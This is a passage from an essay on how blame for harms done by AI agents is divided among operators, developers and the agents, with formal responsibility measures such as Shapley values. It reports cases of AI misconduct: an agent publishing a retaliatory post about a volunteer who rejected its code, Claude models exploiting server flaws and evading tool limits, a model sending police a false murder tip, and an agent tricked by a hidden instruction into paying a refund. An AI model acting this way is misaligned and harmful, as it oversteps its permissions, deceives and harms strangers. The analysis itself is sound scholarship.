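2. Could anyone have foreseen this kind of harm and prevented it at a reasonable cost? If so, that person or organisation is to blame, even if the culprit is an unwelcome one, such as a well-meaning volunteer or a company that everyone depends on.
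3. If nobody could have, is there still something that deserves blame, or only a harm that people wish they could blame on someone? If there is only a harm, it was an accident.

A true gap remains only if the evidence is complete, nobody could reasonably have prevented the harm, and something still deserves blame.

In the matplotlib case, MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the server, and nobody knows who wrote the combative lines in the agent's personality file. Without that evidence, it is hard to say how much blame the operator deserves. But they probably deserve some, because they let the agent publish without review, whoever wrote the lines.

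An agent that writes about its dealings with real people, with no one checking, could obviously publish something false or hurtful about one of them. The operator therefore can't excuse the attack on the volunteer by saying that nobody could have expected it from a bug-fixing agent, though perhaps nobody could have predicted that particular post. Reading the post before it was published would have taken the operator about five minutes. Nyholm suggests that people who supervise a machine are responsible for what they and the machine do together, but an operator who chose not to supervise can't use this to avoid blame. On the second question, then, the case is not a gap, because the operator is to blame. The developers may also deserve some blame.

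The case would be closer to a responsibility gap if the operator had read every draft, the agent had found a way to publish without permission, and the developers had already tested for this as well as anyone knew how. Nobody could then have prevented the attack with reasonable effort, yet Shambaugh might still feel that someone had wronged him. If the agent had moral understanding, it might deserve the blame itself. If it had none, its accusations would be more like a toddler's insults, which can hurt without anyone having done wrong. For a true gap, the agent would have to be capable of wronging Shambaugh but not of deserving blame for it, and it is hard to say what such an agent would be like. The developers and operators would also soon lose their excuse, because after one such attack they would know to expect another.

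## Grounds for dividing blame among operators, deployers and developers

MJ Rathbun's operator probably deserves some blame for letting the agent publish posts that nobody had read, and the developers may deserve some too. Blame is mostly not a fixed total to be divided among them, and treating it as one gives everyone involved a reason to look for more culprits to reduce their own share.

### Whether blame is a fixed sum

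The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985) that adding more guilty people does not in itself reduce anyone's responsibility. Suppose a gunman shoots and kills someone. In a second version of the case, a stranger fires at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. The first gunman has the same intention as before, does the same thing and causes the same death. It would be odd if the stranger's crime made the first gunman half as guilty.

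The case is harder if it takes both bullets to kill the victim. Zimmerman thought that the first gunman was still no less responsible, because every shot depends on circumstances, such as the victim's not wearing a bulletproof vest. One can reasonably disagree, since a second bullet seems to be part of the cause in a way that a missing vest is not. But even if the first gunman is less responsible here, it is because he contributed less to the death, not because the second gunman is also guilty. His contribution would be just as small if the other gun had gone off by accident.

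An operator may have played only a small part in a harm, but the developer's guilt does not make her any less guilty.

Percentages make sense for dividing a fixed amount, such as compensation. Suppose an AI agent's mistake costs a shop €12,000, and the operator, the deployer and the developer were equally careless. The shop should not get back more than it lost, so each might pay €4,000. If new evidence then clears the developer, the other two owe €6,000 each, although neither is more to blame than before.

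The cost of an accident can even be divided without assigning blame or judging whether each party was wicked, careless or merely unlucky. The law article *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame* proposes that each party should pay in proportion to how much its conduct raised the risk of the accident. If a driver's speeding added six percentage points to the risk and a pedestrian's inattention added two, the driver would bear three quarters of the cost.

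People also say things like "it was 80% the company's fault" when they mean only that the company behaved much worse than anyone else. This is harmless unless someone concludes that the others together can bear no more than 20% of the blame.

### Control and foresight

If blaming one party does not reduce the blame that others deserve, each party needs its own assessment, which usually starts with who controlled the harmful step. The user controls that step when using an ordinary tool, but control is divided when an AI agent is involved. The operator decides whether the agent runs, the agent selects its next action, and the developer has shaped how it tends to act.

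Someone can also have the power to intervene but a poor chance of using it well. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that two nearby warships had identified the plane correctly. Their captains did not dispute the Vincennes' identification because they assumed its advanced tracking system gave its crew information they lacked. They could have spoken up, but it would be harsh to blame them as much as if they had known the Vincennes was wrong.

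Another problem is that people can give control away. A driver who lets go of the wheel cannot excuse a crash by saying he was not steering. Porter (2021) bases a theory on this point in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, arguing that people who delegate a task to a machine stay connected to what it does, even if they can no longer control or predict it. They usually include both those who hand over the task on the spot and those who earlier designed, constrained and approved the machine for that kind of task.

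In Porter's view, a harm is attributable to both groups, which makes it a proper basis for judging them but does not by itself make them blameworthy. They are to blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk they imposed on others.

One of Porter's examples is a care home where robots help residents stand up. The developers worked with physical therapists, and the robots adapt to each resident. One day a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders. On Porter's account, the injury is attributable to the people who put the robot to work and to those who designed and approved it. But helping frail people stand and sparing staff heavy lifting are good reasons to accept a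 small risk, so probably nobody is to blame if everyone was careful. The verdict would be different if the home had bought the robots mainly to impress visitors.

Tom's case also shows why foresight matters. A developer is better placed to know how often a system goes wrong, but an operator knows more about the particular task, such as the fact that her agent is writing about real people on a public blog.

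People must also answer for what they should have known. Otherwise, a company could protect itself from blame by cancelling its safety tests. What people should have known depends on how much experience there is with a technology at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a programmer who released one of the first computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. It spread much faster than he had expected. Hardly anyone had experience with worms then, so it is debatable whether he was negligent, but nobody would accept that excuse today. Even so, he knew he was releasing an experiment onto other people's computers, and not knowing how such an experiment will behave is a reason to be more careful with it.

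### Roles, goals and means

A role can determine in advance who has to check for mistakes. A pharmacist who fails to check a dose cannot excuse herself by saying that someone else might have checked it, because checking is her job. This works best in old professions, where people know what to expect of one another. It is much less clear what an operator running an AI agent at home owes to strangers the agent might write to, or how thoroughly a deployer must retest a model the developer has already tested.

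Organisations can also design roles so that the people in them take the blame, as the electricity company's managers did with their supervisor. Someone who fails to perform a duty that nobody could perform is not guilty for failing, but whoever assigned the duty might be guilty for assigning it.

Blame also depends on who chose the goal and who chose the means. If someone tells an agent to empty a stranger's bank account, that person is clearly to blame. Blame is harder to divide when the goal was innocent and the agent chose a bad way of reaching it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of such cases, in which Claude models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around tokens or fees that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade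 the limits of their own browsing tool.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one case in which a model called Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's own code, found a flaw there and ran commands on the server. The analysis was a legitimate goal, but the agent chose the means. If it cannot deserve blame, the remaining candidates are whoever gave it internet access and whoever trained it to keep going.

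Anthropic calls this tendency "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it should stop. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company is changing its training to make persistence less common. A developer's influence over this tendency is a good reason to hold it answerable for how an agent pursues a goal, even when someone else set the goal. Operators still bear some responsibility because their instructions also affect the agent's methods, for example when they tell it never to give up.

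### Profit and prevention

Many people feel that whoever profits from a risk should answer for it. This idea came up after students in Italy posted a YouTube video of themselves assaulting a disabled classmate. Google, which owns YouTube, removed the video two months later. A judge convicted three Google executives of violating data protection law, but an appeal court cleared them in 2012. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the conviction said that Google could not realistically approve every upload, while others thought it immoral for Google to escape liability for damage people suffered through its profitable business.

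The second group has a strong point about who should pay. A company that keeps the gains from an activity and leaves strangers with the losses treats them unfairly, however careful it was. But profit alone is a poor ground for blame. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns shares in an AI company profits from its risks without doing anything wrong, and a hobbyist who gives away dangerous software may be reckless despite earning nothing. Profit bears on blame mainly when it explains a choice, such as when a deployer saves wages by dropping a safety check it knows is necessary.

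Another approach is to look for the party that could have prevented the harm most easily. This will often be the developer. If 50,000 operators each spend five minutes a day reading their agents' drafts, together they spend more than 4,000 hours every day. A developer could instead make agents ask permission before publishing anything about a private person, and would have to build this only once.

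The party that could most easily have prevented a harm is sometimes the victim. Shambaugh could have avoided the attack by accepting the agent's code, which would have taken him a moment, but he had no duty to do so. The ease of preventing a harm therefore matters to blame only if the person also had a duty to prevent it. It is a better guide to who should take on such duties in future than to who is to blame for past harms.

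### Owning what one's system does

Perhaps developers should answer for a system's behaviour even if they did nothing wrong. The philosopher Trystan Goetze argued for this in a 2022 paper on responsibility gaps. Goetze starts from vicarious responsibility, or responsibility for what someone or something else does. A parent apologises when a toddler breaks a neighbour's vase, and citizens may feel that they must make amends for what their country did. Goetze calls this moral entanglement, in which people's lives and identities are so bound up with another's conduct that they ought to take it on as their own. Computing professionals, Goetze argues, are entangled in this way with the systems they make.

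Goetze's account resembles Kiener's strict answerability but gives a different reason for having to respond. Kiener's lorry driver owes an explanation because he helped to cause the death, whereas Goetze's engineer has to respond because of her relationship to the system. Goetze's account is useful when a company's product does harm years after its original designers have left, because the people who now maintain it can take responsibility for what it did, even if none of them wrote the part that failed.

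The obvious objection is that this is not blame. If the toddler broke the vase while the parent was watching as closely as anyone could expect, the neighbour may accept an apology and a new vase, but it would be unfair to think worse of the parent. Some philosophers hold that it can be fitting to resent someone who did nothing wrong but played a part in a harm. It is hard to see what the resentment would be for, once everyone agrees that the person took proper care.

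Goetze's proposal is still useful because refusing to take responsibility for a harm can itself be a fault. A parent who shrugs when their child breaks a vase deserves criticism for shrugging, even if not for the breakage. Likewise, a developer that is not to blame for what its agent did can still be at fault for later insisting that the agent's behaviour has nothing to do with it.

### The moral crumple zone

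When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the person closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame despite having little real control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming this person can protect the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

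One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where they had hardly ever done so. They made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had left them with little practice, and the automation stopped when they most needed its help. The Therac-25 radiation machine also fits the pattern. One of its operators testified that it displayed so many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to safety, that she had become used to them. She therefore did not notice when the machine was about to give a patient an overdose.

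The nearest human can still be to blame. It depends on whether that person could have been expected to prevent the harm, given the time, information and authority they actually had. Software engineers are now a good test case, because one engineer can supervise an enormous amount of work.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, moved from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines. If the Rust version was about as long and the engineer worked ten hours a day, reading all of it in that time would have meant reading 81 lines a minute without a break. At a more careful 300 lines an hour, it would have taken nearly 1,800 hours, or about 45 working weeks.

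So line-by-line review was not feasible. Suppose an engineer runs such a project with dozens of agents, and a flaw in the result later exposes people's passwords. It would be unreasonable to blame her for not reading everything. Random sampling would not have helped much either. If the agents made 5,000 changes, 50 of them dangerous, reading 200 at random would find two of the dangerous ones on average.

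But she could have chosen what to read. If 2% of the code handles passwords, payments and access to other machines, that is 10,700 lines, which she could review carefully in about 36 hours. She could also have made the agents run thorough tests and kept them away from real users' data. An engineer who missed a flaw in an apparently harmless part of the program has a good excuse if she did all this, but not if she never looked at the password code.

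Blame also depends heavily on who set the pace. An engineer who decides for herself to do a year's work in 11 days creates the conditions that make review impossible, so she is not a crumple zone. If her manager assigned her forty agents and a deadline, and would not let her slow down, she is in the same position as the electricity company's supervisor, and the manager should answer for the passwords.

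Other AI systems can do some of the checking, and at the largest scale there is no alternative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts at one minute each. But an earlier, narrower search by an AI agent had missed a group of transcripts, including one that contained a break-in. A person whose only job is to approve the reviewing system's conclusions could easily become another moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little power to prevent.

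### Duties after the act

After a system does something harmful, those in charge of it may also be responsible for finding out what it did, stopping it, telling the people affected and repairing the damage. The false tip sent to the Philadelphia police is a good example, partly because Anthropic built the model, wrote its instructions and ran the test. It was developer, deployer and operator at once, so blame did not have to be divided among separate companies.

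According to Bot Mutiny, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was tasked with inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact details blank and sent the form.

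Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Someone had evidently thought about what could go wrong, so the omission looks more like carelessness than indifference. But it was not hard to foresee that some randomly chosen pages would have forms that reach the police, a hospital or a crisis line. Porter's test of purpose also counts against the company. Practising on web pages is a legitimate aim, but it is doubtful that it justified involving strangers without their knowledge, especially if copies of the pages would have worked as well. Anthropic has since taken some of its tests on public websites offline.

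The delay is a separate matter. The model sent the tip on 18 July. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and alerted the police nine days after that, on 7 October. (Anthropic gives the date of the alert as 8 October.) The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

People who fail to report a harm are usually less to blame if they did not notice it. A driver who scrapes a parked car without feeling it does not wrong the owner by driving on, but a haulage firm that sends out a thousand lorries and never checks them for dents has a weaker excuse. Anthropic was closer to the firm, because it had set up an automated process that acted on other people's websites, and only it could discover what had happened. Fortune reports that the police knew nothing about the tip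 until the company told them. The form also looked as if a witness had filled it in. Whoever runs an agent has a stronger duty to check what it has done if its victims cannot tell that they are victims.

The nine-day delay was shorter but is harder to excuse. Anthropic said that it informed the police as soon as it completed its technical review. It makes sense to finish a review before publishing a report, but Anthropic could have sent the police a short warning on the first day. The tip caused no harm because the police website had marked it as spam, so no detective wasted time on it, but Anthropic could not have counted on that.

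The company then did much of what one would want. It shut down the testing process, added a check for future tests, turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations, and published the case. Blaming companies harshly for incidents they disclose is risky, because companies that never look for incidents will seem better by comparison. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, who found the voluntary disclosure encouraging but thought it showed the need for independent verification. Such verification would also make it easier to blame a company for not looking for incidents.

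### The coding agent, party by party

The matplotlib case is harder because it involved several parties who barely knew of one another. The table below applies each ground to the humans behind MJ Rathbun. The operator was in effect also the deployer.

| Ground | Operator | Makers of OpenClaw | Model companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | Could read drafts or stop the agent | Little after installation | Some, through their own models' behaviour |
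| **Foresight** | Knew that it wrote publicly without review | Knew that agents could edit their own personality files | Could expect some misbehaviour, but not this post |
| **Role** | Should have stood behind the agent's work | No settled duties | Should test their models |
| **Goal and means** | Chose a good goal and allowed almost any means | Supplied the tools | Shaped how the agent pursued its goal |
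| **Profit** | None known | Software was free | Probably some fees |
| **Prevention** | Minutes for each post | Could require approval by default | Could train models not to attack private people |

Nearly every ground supports blaming the operator. They were the nearest human, but they were not a moral crumple zone, because they had set the terms themselves and had plenty of time to read the blog post. They are more to blame because they left the agent running after the attack. The only ground in their favour is that they made no profit, and it would be absurd to excuse an attack on a stranger for that reason. This is a further reason to consider profit only when deciding who should pay.

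The case for blaming the makers of OpenClaw is weaker if blame depends on control over the agent than if it depends on the ability to prevent harm. The makers could not see or stop this agent, and anyone who downloads free software can change how it works. But they chose the default settings, and most people change very little. Prevention seems the better basis for judging those settings, because the makers controlled them even though they did not control the agent. How much blame they deserve depends on what they knew in February 2026 about agents that rewrite their own personalities.

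The model companies influenced the means of the attack, because their training affected how the agent reacted to rejection. An agent less inclined to retaliate would have looked for another bug. But the companies may not have been able to foresee the attack, since a harsh post about a named person is not always wrong, and a company whose model did only part of the work may not have been able to know that no human would read the result. They are to blame if they neglected to test how their models treat people who get in their way, so their blame depends on their conduct before the attack. The agent chose the means more directly than anyone, but it deserves blame only if it has moral understanding.

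New evidence could change some of these verdicts without changing the others. If it emerged that one of the model companies had seen its model write such attacks in testing and released it anyway, that company would deserve far more blame than it seems to now. The operator would deserve as much blame as before, though it might be fair for them to pay Shambaugh less.

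## Calculating shares of responsibility

Nearly all the grounds for blame apply to MJ Rathbun's operator, but listing them doesn't show how much more the operator is to blame than the model companies. Computer scientists have tried to measure this. Their measures start with what caused the harm, then account for what each party believed and what it would have had to give up to act differently. Some also divide a group's blame among its members. The calculations are mostly easy, and most of the disagreement is about what to include in them.

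### Causes in a structural model

A structural model describes a situation with variables and equations, where each equation determines one variable from others. To find out whether something caused an outcome, an analyst sets its variable to a different value, keeps the other equations unchanged, and works out what would have happened.

Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, use the example of a car that a human driver shares with an automatic driving assistant. In words, their equations are:

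- The obstacle detector sends a signal if there is an obstacle.
- The driver brakes if there is an obstacle and she is paying attention.
- The assistant brakes if the driver does or if the detector sends a signal.
- The car crashes if there is an obstacle and neither of them brakes.

Suppose there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted. The detector sends its signal, the assistant brakes and the car doesn't crash. If we switch the detector off in the model, the car crashes, so the signal is a "but-for" cause of the safe outcome.

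Now suppose the detector gives no signal and the car crashes. Changing any one of several causes would have prevented the crash. These include the detector's failure, the driver's inattention, the obstacle, and the assistant's failure to brake, although the assistant did exactly what its equation required. A model like this identifies the causes but does not show which of them were at fault.

The but-for test also fails when there are more causes than the outcome required. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single voter made a difference, so on this test nobody's vote caused the victory. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive in a suitably altered situation, for example if five of the other voters had switched sides.

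### How close an act came to being decisive

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a degree of responsibility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close an agent's conduct came to deciding the outcome. The degree is 0 if the conduct was not a cause. Otherwise it is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the conduct decisive.

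In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one voter's choice decides the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who chose the candidate is decisive and has a degree of 1, while the other five have a degree of 0. In a vote of 1001 to 0, each voter's degree is 1/501.

These numbers are not shares of a whole, because they need not add up to 1. The eleven unanimous voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6, and the six narrow winners' add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) says the degree "does not act like probability at all". This is an advantage if blame is not a fixed sum. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) also reports that the measure predicted how people assign responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual model did.

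Using the degree of responsibility to measure blame, though, would give organisations an incentive to add approvers. Suppose three AI agents review a dangerous code change and all approve it. One other reviewer would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2. With 101 unanimous reviewers, the degree falls to 1/51. Chockler and Halpern point out that low degrees are a good sign in engineering, because they mean the system can survive several failures at once. But being one of 101 reviewers does not make a careless reviewer almost innocent.

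The result also depends on the choice of variables. If the three reviewers are copies of one AI model and always answer alike, it makes more sense to represent them with a single variable, which has a degree of responsibility of 1.

### What the agent believed and what care would have cost

In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0, even though they all did the same thing with the same knowledge. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate "degree of blame", which averages the degree of responsibility over all the situations an agent thought possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. Each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10.

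This still leaves out what else the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the agent's action with each alternative, using this formula:

blameworthiness = added risk × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

The added risk is how much more likely the agent's action made the harm, compared with the alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent. Neither can fall below zero. *N* is larger than any of the costs and determines how much cost can excuse someone. The agent's overall degree is the highest result across all the alternatives.

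In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing raised the risk of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but if *N* is only slightly larger than the cost of dying, Bob's blameworthiness is close to 0. An operator who could have lowered a risk by 0.05 with 2 units of effort has a blameworthiness of 0.04 if *N* is 10, but only 0.025 if *N* is 4. They admit that the choice of *N* is somewhat subjective.

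The choice of probabilities matters even more. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is safe to drive, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities he should have had. People therefore have to settle what an operator should have foreseen before they can use the formula.

The formula goes wrong when somebody else would have done the harm anyway. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) discusses two assassins who fire fatal shots at the same moment, like Zimmerman's two gunmen. If each was certain that the other would fire, neither added any risk, so the formula gives both 0. Beckers holds both responsible. In his view, an agent should minimize the probability of the harm and, among the options that do this equally well, choose the one that makes the agent least likely to cause it. This is a good answer to an operator who says that someone else would soon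 have set up the same reckless agent.

### Dividing a group's blame

A larger version of this problem led to the best-known method of calculating shares. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own restraint would not save the fish. His individual blameworthiness is therefore close to 0, even though the fishermen have together destroyed their livelihood.

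Friedenberg and Halpern instead consider what the group could have achieved by coordinating, and how hard it would have been to coordinate. The fishermen are very blameworthy as a group if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, but much less so if no two of them speak the same language.

One way to divide a group's blame among its members is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each member's share is the average amount they add to the group's blame when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. It is the only method that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's total, renaming the members doesn't change their shares, and a member who contributes at least as much to every possible subgroup in one scenario as in another gets at least as large a share in the first scenario.

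Their example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill everyone thinks should pass. Five members vote against it for private reasons, and it fails. A member who would have lost 2,000 units by changing her vote has a blameworthiness of 0.073. If she would have lost only 500, her blameworthiness is 0.120. Even a member who voted for the bill has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

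The shares add up only if the calculation uses the same beliefs and costs for everyone. The whole committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 when calculated from the first member's beliefs. It is 0.560 when calculated from the beliefs of a colleague who was more pessimistic about the other votes, and that colleague's share is 0.125. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs to use, but suggest they could be the ones society expects of a reasonable agent. This choice is especially difficult in a mixed team, because the developer knows the system, the operator knows the task, and it may be unclear what the AI agent believes.

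Some people will reject the requirement that the shares add up. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, not in definite amounts from each. The requirement also assumes that the group's blame is a total to divide, and Zimmerman's example of the gunmen is a good reason to doubt that. It is safer to read Shapley shares as shares of the *risk* that the parties could have avoided, and to decide separately how guilty each party is.

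### A developer and an operator

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI agent that writes a blog has a 0.10 probability of publishing something defamatory. The developer could have cut this risk to 0.02 by building a confirmation gate, which makes the agent ask before it publishes. The operator could have cut it to 0.05 by reviewing the posts. Both precautions together would have cut it to 0.01. Neither party took its precaution, and the agent defamed someone.

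Together they could have avoided a risk of 0.09. The table ignores costs and shows how much risk each party's precaution removes, depending on which precaution we add first.

| Order | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer first** | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| **Operator first** | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The developer's share is two thirds and the operator's is one third. The order in which we count their precautions matters because the two would mostly have stopped the same posts, so the one counted second adds little. The operator's share is 56% if we count her precaution first and 11% if we count it second.

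A Shapley calculation averages over both orders to split the overlap between the two precautions evenly. This seems fair without a reason to credit the overlap to one party, even though events happened in only one order. The workflow could be such a reason, since a gate exists before an operator reviews anything. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that contributions in a team of language-model agents depend on the workflow, because each agent builds on what earlier ones passed to it. Counting only the first row would give the developer 89%, but the order of events alone doesn't seem to justify crediting the overlap to the developer.

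### Adding the AI

The agent could also have refused to write the post, which would have cut the risk to 0. If the agent counts as a third party, there are six possible orders of the parties, and the avoidable risk rises to 0.10.

| Order | Developer | Operator | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer, operator, AI** | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Developer, AI, operator** | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 |
| **Operator, developer, AI** | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
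| **Operator, AI, developer** | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **AI, developer, operator** | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **AI, operator, developer** | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| **Share of the total** | 33.3% | 18.3% | 48.3% |

The AI gets the largest share because its refusal would have made the other precautions unnecessary. If the AI cannot deserve blame, nearly half the total is left unassigned, and the result depends on how that share is handled.

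| What happens to the AI's share | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| **The humans take it in proportion to their own shares** | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| **The developer takes all of it** | 81.7% | 18.3% |
| **The operator takes all of it** | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The last row exactly reverses the result without the AI, although nobody has acted differently. Experiments with mock jurors can show to whom people assign the AI's share of responsibility, but not who should bear it.

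A better question is which human could have made the agent refuse. If the developer could have trained it to do so, the refusal is one of the developer's own precautions. The developer alone could then have removed the whole risk of 0.10, while the operator could still have removed 0.05. With only these two parties, the Shapley shares are 75% for the developer and 25% for the operator. If nobody could have trained the agent to refuse reliably, no human neglected that precaution, and the original division of two thirds and one third stands.

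### Models for people working with AI

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that Shapley shares put more blame on whoever contributes more to a task. Qi and colleagues would also hold an AI to the standard it ought to meet, even where meeting it would not have changed the outcome.

In their main example, an AI reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. It decides alone when it is confident and otherwise asks a doctor. After an error, they ask whether the doctor would have made the same mistake working alone. If not, they call the error avoidable and hold the AI responsible, along with whoever designed the rule for asking for help. If so, they call the error inevitable. They then hold the doctor responsible if the AI asked for help, and the AI and the designer responsible if it did not.

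A test of this method used a simulated system in which a stronger image-recognition program played the doctor. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 83 inevitable ones where the AI had not asked for help, plus 2 inevitable ones where it had. So the AI and the designer are responsible for 156 errors and the doctor for 2.

The treatment of the 83 errors is odd, because asking for help would not have prevented any of them. Qi and colleagues reply that an AI should always consider whether human help might prevent a mistake. That is a fair criticism of the AI's behavior, but it does not make the AI responsible for those misdiagnoses. The rule is also hard on doctors. If the hospital sent every X-ray to the doctor, she would become responsible for all 85 inevitable errors, even though none of those patients would benefit.

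Many teams make a series of decisions together. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, simulated a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis over many steps. In one run the treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of succeeding if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10. About 46% of this effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest came from the change in the patient's condition. The method uses the Shapley value to divide the 46% between the clinician and the AI. The clinician's mistake at step 10 therefore mattered partly because of what the AI did later.

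*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley method to agents that act repeatedly in an uncertain world and may choose their actions at random. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the cars had braked, car 1 would have had a 0.2 probability of failing to stop, and car 2 a 0.6 probability. They would then have crashed only if both failed to stop, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The avoidable risk is therefore 1 − 0.12 = 0.88.

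To divide responsibility among the agents, Mu and Najib assume that some agents act as they actually did and the others do their best to prevent the crash. Car 1's failure to brake raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.6 if car 2 brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't. Car 1's share is the average increase, 0.64. The same calculation gives car 2 a share of 0.24. For the developer and the operator above, this method gives the same shares as before, 0.06 and 0.03.

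Car 1 has the larger share because it was better able to stop. That is reasonable if both cars were in as good condition as anyone could expect. But if car 1's owner had let its brakes get as bad as car 2's, car 1's share would have been only 0.32. A company could lower its AI agent's responsibility in the same way by making the agent worse at preventing harm. Starting the model earlier and including the owner's option to maintain the brakes would fix this.

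Mu and Najib also let agents consider responsibility when planning, by subtracting from each agent's reward a penalty proportional to its expected responsibility. An agent that can affect its own ability to prevent harm would then have a reason to stay incapable, unless the model also counts that choice towards the agent's responsibility. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

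All these methods require knowing what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For software, one can sometimes find out by running it again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that returns to one step of an agent's work, lets the agent choose again, and repeats this many times to see how often the outcome changes. The step that seems responsible is often not the cause. For example, when a hidden instruction tricks a customer-service agent into paying a refund, the step that issues the refund only carries out a decision made one step earlier. On a 2025 benchmark, language models that only read the record identified the step at fault about 14% of the time.

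Testing one step at a time is also misleading when two steps cause a failure only in combination, because each can look fully responsible. In an artificial test of such a case, the tool's Shapley calculation gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to an even split of the true total of 0.91.

Replaying an agent's run requires the exact state the agent was in. Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools so that no real refunds went out. MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the server, so nobody can replay the attack on Shambaugh. Nor can anyone rerun a human operator's decision to measure how often she would have read the post.

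### Choices that come before the calculation

Someone first has to decide who counts as a player. In the invented example, suppose the developer is two companies, one that makes the model and one that makes the software around it, and the confirmation gate works only if both do their part. The risks are unchanged. The two companies now get 29.6% each, and the operator's share rises from 33.3% to 40.7%, because neither company can achieve anything without the other, while she can act alone. It would be absurd to blame her more because of how her suppliers organised their business.

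Someone also has to decide what each party should have done, which is the subject of the earlier arguments about foresight, roles and prevention. If nobody could reasonably expect an operator to read every post, her review does not belong in the calculation, and the developer's share is 100%. If nobody could reasonably expect the developer to add a confirmation gate, the operator's share is 100%. The example assumed that both precautions should have been taken, and that assumption affected the result much more than the averaging did.

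Finally, the calculation does not determine whether a player is fit for blame. Beckers takes an AI system to be in control of any action that results from the correct operation of its program, and he treats responsibility as weaker than blame. This is a sensible way to make the definition usable, but the definition then also applies to much simpler machines. A smoke alarm with a flat battery can have a degree of responsibility of 1 for a death in a fire, even though the person to blame is whoever should have changed the battery.

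## How people divide blame in experiments

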